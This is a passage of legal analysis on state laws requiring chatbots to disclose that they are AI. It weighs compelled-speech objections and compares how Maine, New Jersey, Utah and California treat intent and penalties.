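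The compelled-speech objection is fairly weak for commercial chatbots. Since *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court has allowed states to require factual, uncontroversial disclosures in advertising if they are reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome. "This is an AI" should usually meet that test, and Maine's law does not cover a bot that writes poems and sells nothing. New Jersey's law is more vulnerable because it also covers political persuasion. A volunteer whose bot posts honest arguments for a candidate must label it, even if she does not intend to mislead anyone. A legislature could avoid most of this difficulty by requiring proof of intent only for election-related bots.

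Another worry is that a law that doesn't require intent treats a liar and an unlucky company alike. The seller in (A) ordered its agent to deny being a bot, while the seller in (D) told its agent to disclose, yet both commit the same violation under Maine's law. New Jersey's penalties rise with the number of offences, not with blame, so an unlucky seller with many customers could pay more than a small seller that deceives deliberately.

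Utah considers intent when setting the penalty, so a court deciding a fine must consider whether the supplier acted "knowingly or intentionally to deceive". Similarly, the Utah Legislature's *S.B. 131* (2024) lets a judge in a criminal case treat the intentional or knowing use of AI to commit a crime as a reason for a harsher sentence. California's unsuccessful AB 410 would have kept a separate rule for people who deceive deliberately.

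Under either arrangement, a regulator that wants a heavier penalty still has to find evidence of what people at the company were thinking, but without that evidence it can seek a lighter one. In (C), failing to prove intent would reduce the seller's fine in Utah, whereas under section 17941 it would probably end the case.
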